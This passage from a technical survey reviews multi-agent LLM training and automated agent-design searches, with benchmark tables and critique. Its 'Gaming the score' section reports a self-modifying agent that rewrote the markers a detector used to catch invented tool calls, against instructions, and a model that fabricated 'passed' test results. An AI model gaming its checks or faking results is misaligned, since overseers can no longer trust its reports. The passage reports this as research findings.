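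Feng and colleagues tested the requests separately from training by taking away a tool at random while a sub-agent was working. The system recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. They also had the orchestrator check on sub-agents at fixed intervals. More frequent checks helped recovery but cost more, and on ordinary GAIA2 tasks they could interrupt the work and lower the overall success rate.

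### Credit for each report

OPOD and PARL do not train the sub-agents. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Delegation to Coordination* that such sub-agents can't adapt to the way the orchestrator delegates, and that if the trained model plays both roles after release, the orchestrator works with sub-agents it never trained with. Their method, LEAD-RL, trains one model in both roles on complete logs of the team's work.

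This brings back the problem of the idle checker and the blameless historian. LEAD-RL addresses it by judging each sub-agent's report separately. The system attempts every question four times and computes the team's advantage for each attempt, meaning how much better or worse it did than the average. A judge model then labels each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the assignment, the report and what the sub-agent's tools returned, but not the team's final answer, so it can't simply label every report from a winning team helpful.

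The label decides which part of the team's advantage the sub-agent receives:

| Label | Team did better than average | Team did worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Rewarded | No change |
| Neutral | Rewarded | Penalised |
| Harmful | No change | Penalised |

A report can count as helpful without containing the answer if it rules out a plausible wrong candidate with supporting evidence. An unsupported guess is neutral even if it is correct. The label also becomes neutral when the judge's confidence is below 0.8.

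In the Einstein team, the historian's report on the wrong university would probably not be penalized in attempt 4 if the judge found the date accurate and useful. The checker's "Looks right" would be neutral, so it would still receive the team's rewards and penalties. LEAD-RL protects good work from penalties and stops rewarding misleading work, but it does little about an agent that contributes nothing.

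The comparison of training methods used BrowseComp and a 124-billion-parameter model. All three kinds of reinforcement learning started from the same fine-tuned model.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) | Critical path (steps) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.50 | 27.11 | 12.89 | 403 | 1.35 |
| Then reinforcement learning of the orchestrator only | 70.39 | 27.42 | 11.21 | 422 | 1.42 |
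| Then both roles, with equal credit | 71.00 | 21.15 | 13.84 | 323 | 1.39 |
| Then both roles, with credit by report (LEAD-RL) | 73.49 | 31.52 | 9.87 | 244 | 1.71 |

Equal credit led to fewer helpful reports and more harmful ones, as expected from the theory. Training the orchestrator alone raised the speed-up from 1.35 to 1.42, but the critical path grew longer and accuracy fell. This is effectively the redundant sub-agent problem from the worked example, on a real benchmark.

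The accuracy differences are less convincing. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two independent results is about 1.8 points. LEAD-RL's leads of 2.49 points over equal credit and 1 point over fine-tuning alone could both be chance. The same judge model supplied the labels for training and for the table, so part of the rise in helpful reports may come from the model learning to match this judge's criteria. The fall in critical steps, 39% below the fine-tuned model, is the firmest result, and it is interesting because the reward did not include steps or tokens. Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports mean fewer follow-up searches, but they didn't test this.

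Most of the system's total gain came from fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy with sub-agents from 58.0% to 72.5%. Training as a whole clearly taught the model to use sub-agents. Turning them on changed accuracy from 59.0% to 58.0% before training and raised it from 66.5% to 73.5% afterwards.

### When equal credit works

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, deliberately give every agent the same reward, and it works. Their teams have no orchestrator and no roles. Each agent is a copy of one small model, with its own copy of the task, and can message any teammate or read its own messages whenever it likes. The reward is

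$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \cdot \frac{\text{tokens used by the team}}{\text{tokens allowed}}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent finds the answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half of its allowance earns 0.875, and a failing team earns 0 however little it spends. An agent with nothing to add therefore does best for its team by staying quiet.

The method compares whole teams instead of assigning credit to individual agents. Eight teams attempt each problem, and every token that a team's agents write receives that team's advantage over the other seven. Credit for behaviour that is equally common in winning and losing teams cancels out, as it did for the checker in the table of four attempts, and it does so more reliably with eight attempts.

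Jha, Faria and colleagues trained teams of four and tested teams of up to 16. In one task, each agent holds a private number, and some agent has to submit the complete sorted list. The task gets much harder as the team grows. If each number reaches a given agent with probability 0.9, that agent has all of them with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 in a team of four but only 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21 in a team of 16. With eight agents, the trained teams solved over 25 times as many problems as the best baseline. That ratio overstates the result, because an agent that doesn't communicate can't solve the task, and the prompt explained what to share and gave example messages.

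The second task, finding the exit from a maze, is a harder test because each agent could succeed alone. The baseline is best-of-N, in which N agents trained to work alone try separately and one success is enough. Communicating teams cut repeated exploration by nearly half. Their largest gain over the baseline was 9.4 percentage points, or about 18 of 192 attempts (32 mazes with six runs each), but typical gains were smaller.

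Rewarding each agent only for its own success worked worse, because an agent was not rewarded for using tokens to help a teammate. LEAD-RL partly avoids this problem by basing its rewards on the team's result and using the labels only as a filter.

The two papers disagree about equal credit, but they test it on very different tasks. One uses mazes, which have a definite exit, and models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. LEAD-RL's agents search the web for hundreds of steps, and a confident but wrong report can mislead the whole team. With four attempts at a question, equal credit is unlikely to average out that much noise.

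The token charge also trains teams to decide when to stop, which other methods mostly left out. Zhang divides orchestration into deciding when to create an agent, whom to give the work, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. As of May 2026, none of the methods in the survey explicitly trained the stopping decision with reinforcement learning. The teams trained by Jha and colleagues get a higher reward if they stop once they have the answer, but failure always earns 0, so they get no reward for giving up on a hopeless search.

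## Searching for better agent designs

A design search can change any part of the program around a model, including the prompts, the tools, the number of agents and the order in which they act. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), often shortened to ADAS, describes such a search by its search space, its search algorithm and an evaluation function that scores each design. The first two are also the parts of Fang and colleagues' optimiser.

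The search itself is a loop. For the Einstein team, it could run as follows:

1. A model proposes a design, such as a planner and a researcher.
2. The program runs the design on a set of questions with known answers.
3. The program stores the design with its score and, in some methods, its logs.
4. The model reads the stored results and proposes a changed design, perhaps one that gives the planner the full search results.

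Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out, and the best design goes into use. AutoAgents and EvoAgent write a new team for every task, while design search finds one design and reuses it. The search is expensive because every candidate has to run on many questions. A $300 search adds 30 cents to each question if the design answers 1,000 questions, and 0.3 cents if it answers 100,000.

### Agents that a model writes as code

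In Hu and colleagues' method, Meta Agent Search, each agent is a Python function that takes a question and returns an answer. The researchers supply fewer than 100 lines of basic code for calling a model and formatting prompts. A "meta agent", which ran on GPT-4, writes the rest:

1. The program fills an archive with known designs, such as chain-of-thought prompting, and their scores.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new idea and writes the code for it. Its prompt asks for "interestingly new" agents as well as high scores.
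3. It reviews its code twice, checking for novelty and mistakes.
4. The program runs the new agent on validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent tries to fix it, up to five times.
5. The agent and its score go into the archive, and the next round starts.

The searches ran for 25 or 30 rounds, and the agents they produced ran on GPT-3.5. These are the scores on separate test questions:

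| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Search over prompts only | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |
| ARC (grid puzzles) | 8.0 | not tested | 13.7 |

The gains are large on reading and maths, but on MMLU and GPQA they are about the size of the margins of error, a little over 3 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge those questions need, which a better workflow can't supply. A search cost about $500 on ARC and $300 on the other benchmarks.

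The best ARC agent has GPT-3.5 write five candidate programs for a puzzle, collects criticism of each from a simulated human and three "experts", revises each program up to three times and combines the best. That takes up to 41 model calls, against five or six for the majority-voting baseline, so extra computation could explain some of the gain, as with AutoAgents. Oddly, the published code removes repetition from the criticism by splitting it into single words and putting them in a Python set, which drops duplicates but doesn't keep the words in order. The revising step therefore receives a jumble of words. The agent still came first, so much of its advantage probably comes from writing several programs and testing them on the puzzle's examples.

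The baselines in Hu and colleagues' tests also look weak. GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought prompting scored only 34.9% on GSM8K there, but 80.4% on similar English school maths problems in the AgentVerse tests. Something in Hu and colleagues' set-up, perhaps the strict output format, seems to have held the simple agents back. Part of what the search found may have been ways around this limitation.

Luck in the search also matters. When Hu and colleagues repeated the maths search with an empty archive, the best agent scored 67.5 instead of 53.4. They think the lack of examples encouraged wider exploration. The higher score could also mean that two searches on the same task can differ by as much as the whole reported gain. The margins of error don't cover such variation because they reflect only the sample of test questions.

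Hu and colleagues' archive may not help in its original form. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, found that showing the meta agent all previous designs worked worse than showing it none. An evolutionary approach did better.

### AFlow: a tree of workflows

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also represents designs as code, but gives the search more structure. A workflow is a set of model calls connected by ordinary program logic. The search can use ready-made building blocks, such as "review and revise", "ensemble" and "test", and changes only the prompts and the connections.

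AFlow arranges whole workflows in a tree, in which each one is a modified copy of its parent. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends more effort on promising branches without abandoning the rest. In each round, the program picks an existing workflow to modify, with probability

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

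where $n$ is the number of workflows under consideration, $s_i$ is a workflow's score, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. If three workflows score 90, 88 and 80 points, their chances are about 61%, 31% and 8%. The blank starting workflow is always among the options, so the search can start afresh at any time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reads the chosen workflow's logs and a list of earlier changes to it, including whether each one helped, and makes a new change. The program runs the changed workflow five times on the validation questions and adds the outcome to the original workflow's list. On GSM8K, one round added a review step that overwrote carefully reasoned answers without any reasoning of its own, and accuracy fell. The search could then return to the earlier workflow and try a different change, with the failed one now on its list.

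Each search had up to 20 rounds, using a fifth of each dataset for validation and the rest for testing. These are the test scores with GPT-4o-mini running the workflows:

| Benchmark | Plain call | Best hand-designed method | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
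| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH (hardest problems) | 48.6 | 50.8 | 35.4 | 56.2 |

AFlow averaged 80.3, while the best hand-designed method overall, majority voting over five answers, averaged 76.0. The paper reports this difference as a relative gain of 5.7%. The largest gain is on MBPP, where AFlow found a workflow that writes and runs tests. The hand-designed methods are general prompting schemes, so part of this gain comes from running code.

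Meta Agent Search did worse than a plain LLM call on five of the six benchmarks. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to its search algorithm, which keeps past designs in a simple list. They had an interest in beating it, but the size of the failure is still surprising, because a search that can start from known designs should at least be able to return one of them. Either the search picked a poor design based on the validation questions, or the rerun had a fault.

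AFlow's search is fairly cheap. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), by a separate team, reports that a search with the recommended settings costs about $44.

### MaAS: a different design for each question

Meta Agent Search and AFlow each produce one design for a whole dataset, which is wasteful if some questions are easy. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) instead presents MaAS, a method that learns a probability distribution over designs. MaAS borrows the "supernet" from neural network research, where one large network contains many smaller ones.

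The MaAS supernet has several layers, each of which can use operators such as chain-of-thought prompting, ReAct or a debate between agents. A small controller network scores the operators for each question. It activates them from the highest score down until their combined score passes a threshold, then moves to the next layer. One operator ends the process, so an easy sum may need only one model call, while a hard algebra problem gets a debate.

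Training favours designs that succeed cheaply. The program samples several designs for a question and weights each one by

$$m_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_i p_i} - \lambda\,\frac{C_k}{\sum_i C_i}$$

where $p_k$ measures how well design $k$ answered and $C_k$ is its cost in tokens. Suppose two designs answer equally well but use 3,000 and 1,000 tokens, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. Their weights are 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.2 and 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, so training shifts probability towards the cheaper one. The operators can change too, when a model reads the results and rewrites an operator's prompt or structure.

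Zhang, Niu and colleagues report that MaAS scores 0.54% to 11.82% above existing systems across six benchmarks of maths, programming and tool use, at 6% to 45% of their running cost. On MATH, MaAS cost 15% as much as AFlow to train and 25% as much to run. The savings are more convincing than the smallest accuracy gains. MaAS has to judge difficulty from the question before work begins, whereas an orchestrator like AOrchestra's can react to results.

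### An agent that rewrites its own code

In all three methods, the meta agent is separate from the agents it designs, so better agents don't improve the meta agent. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed an alternative called the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Practical systems can't produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a change is an improvement instead.

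The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts from one simple coding agent with a frozen model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Changing an agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself.

In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of agents. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of one of the parent's failures and describes one general improvement. The parent then makes this change to a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and then more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

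The choice of parent depends on an agent's score and on how many working children it already has:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of tasks solved and $n$ is the number of working children. An agent that solves 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets about 0.27, so the program is more likely to choose the weaker but less explored agent. This helped in the SWE-Bench Verified run, where the line leading to the best agent included two versions that scored below their parents.

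After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-Bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The search had added fairly ordinary features. The editing tool could now view part of a file and replace a single passage, whereas the original could only overwrite whole files. The agent also tried again if its solution was empty or changed only test files, and used a model to choose among several attempts. The best open-source agent built by people solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-Bench tasks, so the search roughly matched human work despite starting from a deliberately weak agent.

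Three comparison runs removed parts of the method:

| Version | SWE-Bench Verified (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, so each change builds on the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive matters most. Without it, one bad change hampers everything after it. On SWE-Bench, the full system gained 30 points and the version with a fixed modifier gained 19, so self-modification added 11. On Polyglot, the full system leads that version by five tasks. Some of its lead may come from extra spending. Its SWE-Bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without self-modification and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation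 of 2.3 points, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no repeats for the reduced versions.

### Gaming the score

In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the DGM to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a very long context, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text, including "passed" tests that had never run. The program put special markers in the log whenever an agent actually used a tool, so if those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and scored between 0 and 2, with higher scores for fewer invented calls.

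One agent in the 150-round run scored 1.67 legitimately, building on improvements such as removing invented tool calls from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had replaced the markers the detector looked for with a different log format, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The detector could then no longer catch invented tool calls, and the model could keep making them.

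Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this "objective hacking" and report that it was more common when the agents could see the checking code, though it happened in this run even with that code hidden. It requires no intent to cheat, because the search rewards any change that raises the score. People found the problem by reading the changed code. Without that inspection, the loop would have recorded a complete success. Self-modification can also make agents less safe, which is a separate problem because it can happen even when the score is accurate.

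### Successors up to 2026

Later versions changed how the search picks a parent and what it learns from. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent partly by the results of its descendants, since a mediocre agent can lead to excellent ones. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) criticizes DGM for basing each change on a single agent's log on a single task, and uses comparisons instead. *FlowScout* (2026) extends AFlow's tree search to workflows with tools and chooses each change according to the failure. For example, if a tool receives invalid inputs, the search rewrites the prompt that produces them.

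The DGM used fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the later Hyperagents system also lets the agent edit the procedure for making changes, and improves performance across domains. *Hyperagents* (2026) covers coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading olympiad maths, so the approach is no longer limited to programming tasks.

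*ADIAS* (2026) compares searches that can edit only prompts, a fixed set of components, or all of the code. Searching over prompts is the most controlled, but it can't add a module that the task requires. Searching over all the code can reach higher scores but is much harder to do well. ADIAS searches over all the code and narrows the search using prior knowledge of the task and a record of unresolved faults.

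*SelfSearch* (2026), which searches without a reward, is the clearest sign of falling costs. Its search cost $4.03, and its agent solved 73 of 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1. That tied it with Codex for first place in a comparison with nine existing agent programs that ran on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### Whether a design transfers

A design is more useful if it also works on new tasks. The agents that Meta Agent Search found on MGSM did well on other maths tasks, scoring up to 69.5% on GSM8K against 43.6% for the best baseline. On DROP they scored up to 71.9, above the best hand-designed agent's 65.8 but below the 79.4 of an agent designed for DROP. They brought no clear benefit on MMLU or GPQA. The doubt about the baselines also applies to the maths results, because those baselines ran in the same framework.

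The DGM's transfer between benchmarks is better evidence. The agent from the SWE-Bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent designed for Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of the SWE-Bench tasks, against 20.0% for the starting agent, a difference of nine tasks out of 200 that could be chance.

A design found by searching with one model gives mixed results when moved to another. The table shows the percentage of tasks the new model solved with a simple agent and with the transferred design.

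| Search and benchmark | New model | Simple agent or plain call | Found design |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-Bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| DGM, SWE-Bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| DGM, Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| DGM, Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| AFlow, HumanEval | GPT-4o | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| SelfSearch, SWE-Bench Verified | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7 | 83.3 and 85.0 (two designs) |
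| SelfSearch, SWE-Bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0 | 79.2 and 76.7 (two designs) |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude from both benchmarks that the DGM's improvements generalise across models. The SWE-Bench results support this, but on Polyglot the gain fell from 16 points with the original model, o3-mini, to about 1 point with a different model, which suggests that the search had mostly fixed problems specific to o3-mini. Similarly, a workflow that AFlow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8 on HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini, below the 91.6 of simple majority voting. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues conclude that different models need different workflows.

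### Whether the search overfits its test tasks

A search that tries dozens of designs and keeps the best will favour some that were lucky on the tasks used to score them. The DGM's Polyglot results suggest how large this effect can be. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the smaller set wasn't noticeably easier. About 7 of the 24 points gained in the search therefore disappeared on the whole benchmark, which isn't a fully independent test because it includes the original 50 tasks.

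The SWE-Bench score has no such check, because the 200 tasks behind it also helped to rank the leading agents during the search. The model that diagnosed failures also saw the benchmark's private tests, which could have let solutions leak into the agents' code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reply that they found no memorised answers in the logs or code changes, and that the designs worked on other benchmarks and models. The transfer to Polyglot is good evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't show how much of the 50.0% is luck.

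AFlow separates its validation and test questions more cleanly than Meta Agent Search does. Meta Agent Search also had a split, but on ARC, Hu and colleagues picked the top three agents by their test scores, so the 13.7% is somewhat inflated.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports a related case, in which an agent running Kimi K3 searched for a formula to fit data. After 7.3 minutes, its formula scored 0.961 on the development data and 0.593 on hidden data outside the range of the development data (1 is a perfect fit). Further optimisation led the agent away from the formula that turned out to generalise best. More search can therefore make the final result worse, even while the score that guides it improves.

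### Whether newer models make the designs unnecessary

The DGM's search on Polyglot raised its agent's score with o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the unmodified starting agent improved the score about as much, to 32.0%.

On SWE-Bench, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was newer than the model used in the search, yet it scored only 19.0% with the starting agent, compared with 59.5% with the design the search found. The stronger model couldn't make up for the starting agent's tool, which overwrites whole files. When tools are the bottleneck, the gains from better tools and a better model add up.

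Agent designs are less often the bottleneck now. SelfSearch's starting agent already solved 75% to 82% of its SWE-Bench tasks, and the designs it found added 1.6 to 4.2 points. The percentages fit a test of 120 tasks, so each gain would be two to five tasks. AFlow's gain over a plain model call on HumanEval also shrank, from 7.7 points with GPT-4o-mini to 2.3 with GPT-4o, although scores that high leave little room for improvement.

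Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept that better models allow simpler agents on current coding benchmarks. They argue that models can't absorb some components, such as advanced tools, external memory and parallel workflows, and that harder tasks will still need them. That is plausible for tools and memory, which give a model access to things outside its weights, but less so for the prompts and rounds of criticism that make up much of what Meta Agent Search found. Live-SWE-agent, which builds its own tools while it works on a task, suggests that a capable model may be able to do some of the design work during the task, with no search beforehand.

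### When a search pays for itself

El and colleagues compared the total cost of designing and running automatically designed agents with the cost of human-designed ones. Automated design was cheaper on only two datasets, and only once the agents had processed more than 15,000 examples. On the other datasets, the performance gain didn't justify the design cost at any scale. Spread over 15,000 examples, a $300 search adds 2 cents per example and a $22,000 search adds about $1.47.

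A $4 search adds almost nothing to the cost per task, even if the design is used for only a few hundred tasks. But an agent that makes 41 calls per question is still expensive to run, and a search that scores only accuracy does not favor agents that make fewer calls.

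## Comparing adaptive teams with a strong single agent

AOrchestra cost 11 times as much per GAIA question as a ReAct agent using the same model, and most comparisons between teams and single agents don't correct for such differences. A fair test gives both sides the same model, tools and budget, lets the single agent use its budget for repeated attempts, and includes enough tasks to tell a gain from luck.

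It is hard to give a team and a single agent equal budgets, because tokens, money, steps and running time are all reasonable measures. Agents in a team read one another's messages, so their input grows much faster than their output. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured token use on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. The team read 38,788 tokens per problem and wrote 21,185, while the single agent read 176 and wrote 1,917.

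A single agent can do better by attempting a task several times, because a model's answers vary. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a task has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of solving it at least once in three independent attempts. A team that uses three times the tokens to reach 60% therefore does worse than the single agent, provided something can pick out the successful attempt. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) does not compare its teams with repeated attempts by a single agent. Its teams of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano averaged 89.1% on a navigation puzzle, against 10.0% for the stronger GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 had only one attempt, while the workflows in the study cost from a cent to more than three dollars per set of 20 puzzles.

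Fifty tasks are too few for most purposes. At scores near 50%, each result has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap between two systems must reach nearly 20 points to pass the usual 95% threshold. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 770 tasks, or somewhat fewer if both systems attempt the same ones.

### SwarmBench

SwarmBench, the benchmark behind SwarmExp, tests ten models as orchestrators on eight tasks with 50 examples each. Three tasks are mainly about dividing work, three about delegating it and two about combining results. Gao, Jin and colleagues built two of the tasks from scratch. In the batch download task, sub-agents search a simulated website for an average of 11 files among drafts, duplicates and outdated versions. In the treasure hunt, the orchestrator can't move, so it sends out fast "scouts" to find keys and open chests, and slower "carriers" to bring the chests back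 across a hidden map.

The table compares four of the systems. When a model orchestrates, its sub-agents come from a shared pool of six cheaper models, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Task | GPT-5-mini alone | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 orchestrating | GPT-5.4 orchestrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level maths | 20.00 | 31.56 | 44.00 | 82.97 |
| Batch download | 45.66 | 40.11 | 34.30 | 87.84 |
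| Questions about many long documents | 18.20 | 16.10 | 40.36 | 48.82 |
| Reviewing a paper from several perspectives | 68.56 | 65.42 | 78.24 | 77.17 |
| Finding the cause of a software failure | 1.02 | 3.19 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Treasure hunt | 2.13 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 10.33 |
| Writing a long survey article | 33.43 | 26.19 | 40.50 | 48.19 |
| Filling a table from web searches | 6.32 | 7.01 | 19.05 | 38.67 |
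| Average | 24.41 | 23.76 | 33.05 | 50.49 |

GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator, and Qwen3-30b was the worst, with an average of 25.15. GPT-5-mini was the best single agent. GPT-5.4's team scored 26 points higher than GPT-5-mini, but that gap mixes the effect of a team with the effect of a stronger model. The single agents all came from the cheap pool, and nobody ran GPT-5.4 alone.

Banning the orchestrator from using tools or answering by itself should limit this effect, as should hiding part of some tasks from it. But the orchestrator can see almost all of each maths problem. Qwen3-30b ranked last on average but third of ten on maths, where it scored 69.00, more than twice the best single agent's score. A model trained to reason about maths can probably work out much of the solution while it decides what to delegate.

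Haiku is the one orchestrator that was also tested alone. Orchestrating raised its average by 9.3 points, although it did worse on batch downloads and software failures. Gao, Jin and colleagues also gave a single Haiku agent the team's average budget on four tasks and let it keep revising its answer until the budget ran out. Its score on survey articles rose from 26.19 to 31.25, still well below the team's 40.50. The team also kept its lead on the document questions and web searches, but not on software failures. This is decent evidence for a team and close to a fair test, except that the team could draw on six models.

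Much simpler ways of using the same six models also help. Majority voting among them scored 26.66 on web searches, beating the teams led by Haiku (19.05), Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-30b. On the document questions, voting scored 34.92, against 40.36 for Haiku's team. So a team with a weak orchestrator improves little on voting, and on some tasks it does worse.

Gemini-3-flash saved the most time by running sub-agents in parallel, although it ran only a moderate number at once. An LLM judge also rated how well the orchestrators divided the work, delegated it and combined the results, and they scored lowest on combining results. The judge's ratings correlated with one human annotator's at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so this pattern is plausible but not precise. Newer models such as DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.8 have since appeared, so the ranking of orchestrators is already dated.

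### The same budget for every arrangement

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest controlled comparison. They kept the prompts and tools the same and compared a single agent with four fixed kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without checking them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns work to the agents and checks it.
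- Decentralised: the agents debate until they agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator runs the team, but the agents can also talk to one another.

The comparison covered 260 configurations across six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. The percentages in brackets are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Highest team score reported | Lowest team score reported |
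|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9 | 63.1, centralised (+81%) | independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 34.7, decentralised (+9%) | independent (−35%) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4, decentralised (+6%) | (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4 | 35.0, independent (+2%) | 27.8, centralised (−19%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 51.1, hybrid (−2%) | 44.4, independent (−15%) |
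| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6, hybrid (−39%) | 17.0, independent (−70%) |

Task structure explains the extremes. A question about a merger splits into news, company filings and effects on operations, which three agents can research at the same time. Crafting a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting, in that order. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. The messages between them used tokens that the single agent spent on the task.

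Kim and colleagues report an average effect of −0.3% across 24 combinations of benchmark and team. This average depends mostly on which benchmarks they chose, so it doesn't show that teams make no difference. Without Finance Agent it would be about −15%, and without PlanCraft about +10%.

Their best-known result is a ceiling: once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, extra agents tend to hurt. The number comes from a regression in which, with the other terms set aside, the effect of adding agents is

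$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at $P = 0.040 / 0.236 \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. But the 0.040 has a 95% range from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could lie a good way to either side.

Kim and colleagues call the ceiling their most robust finding. I think this overstates it, because the statistic they cite belongs to a different term in the regression. That term shows only that teams do well on tasks where a single agent also does well.

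The term that describes the ceiling was not statistically significant in the stricter checks. The rule held in 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, but each of those scores rests on only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points. The 45% figure is best treated as a rough guide.

The budgets were not fully equal either. Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt, but the centralised team must have used about three times as many tokens in total as the single agent. Overall, the two succeeded almost equally often (46.3% for the team and 46.6% for the single agent), yet the single agent had three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The teams' losses to the single agent are therefore stronger evidence than their gains over it.

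On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models within a centralised team. In all three model families, strong sub-agents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak sub-agents under a strong one. SwarmBench varies only the orchestrator, but the choice of sub-agent models may matter more.

Kim and colleagues found that, under a fixed budget, each agent has too little room to reason in teams of more than three or four, although teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient team size for building web applications at about eight agents, where tokens per agent are lowest. This is a weak definition of efficiency because total tokens rise with every agent added.

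### What a message leaves out

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent has in its context, and $M$ the messages that agents in a team pass on. If the messages are produced from $C$ alone, the data processing inequality from information theory gives

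$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. Summarising can lose information about the answer but can't add any. In the Einstein run, $C$ contained both degrees and $M$ contained only the diploma.

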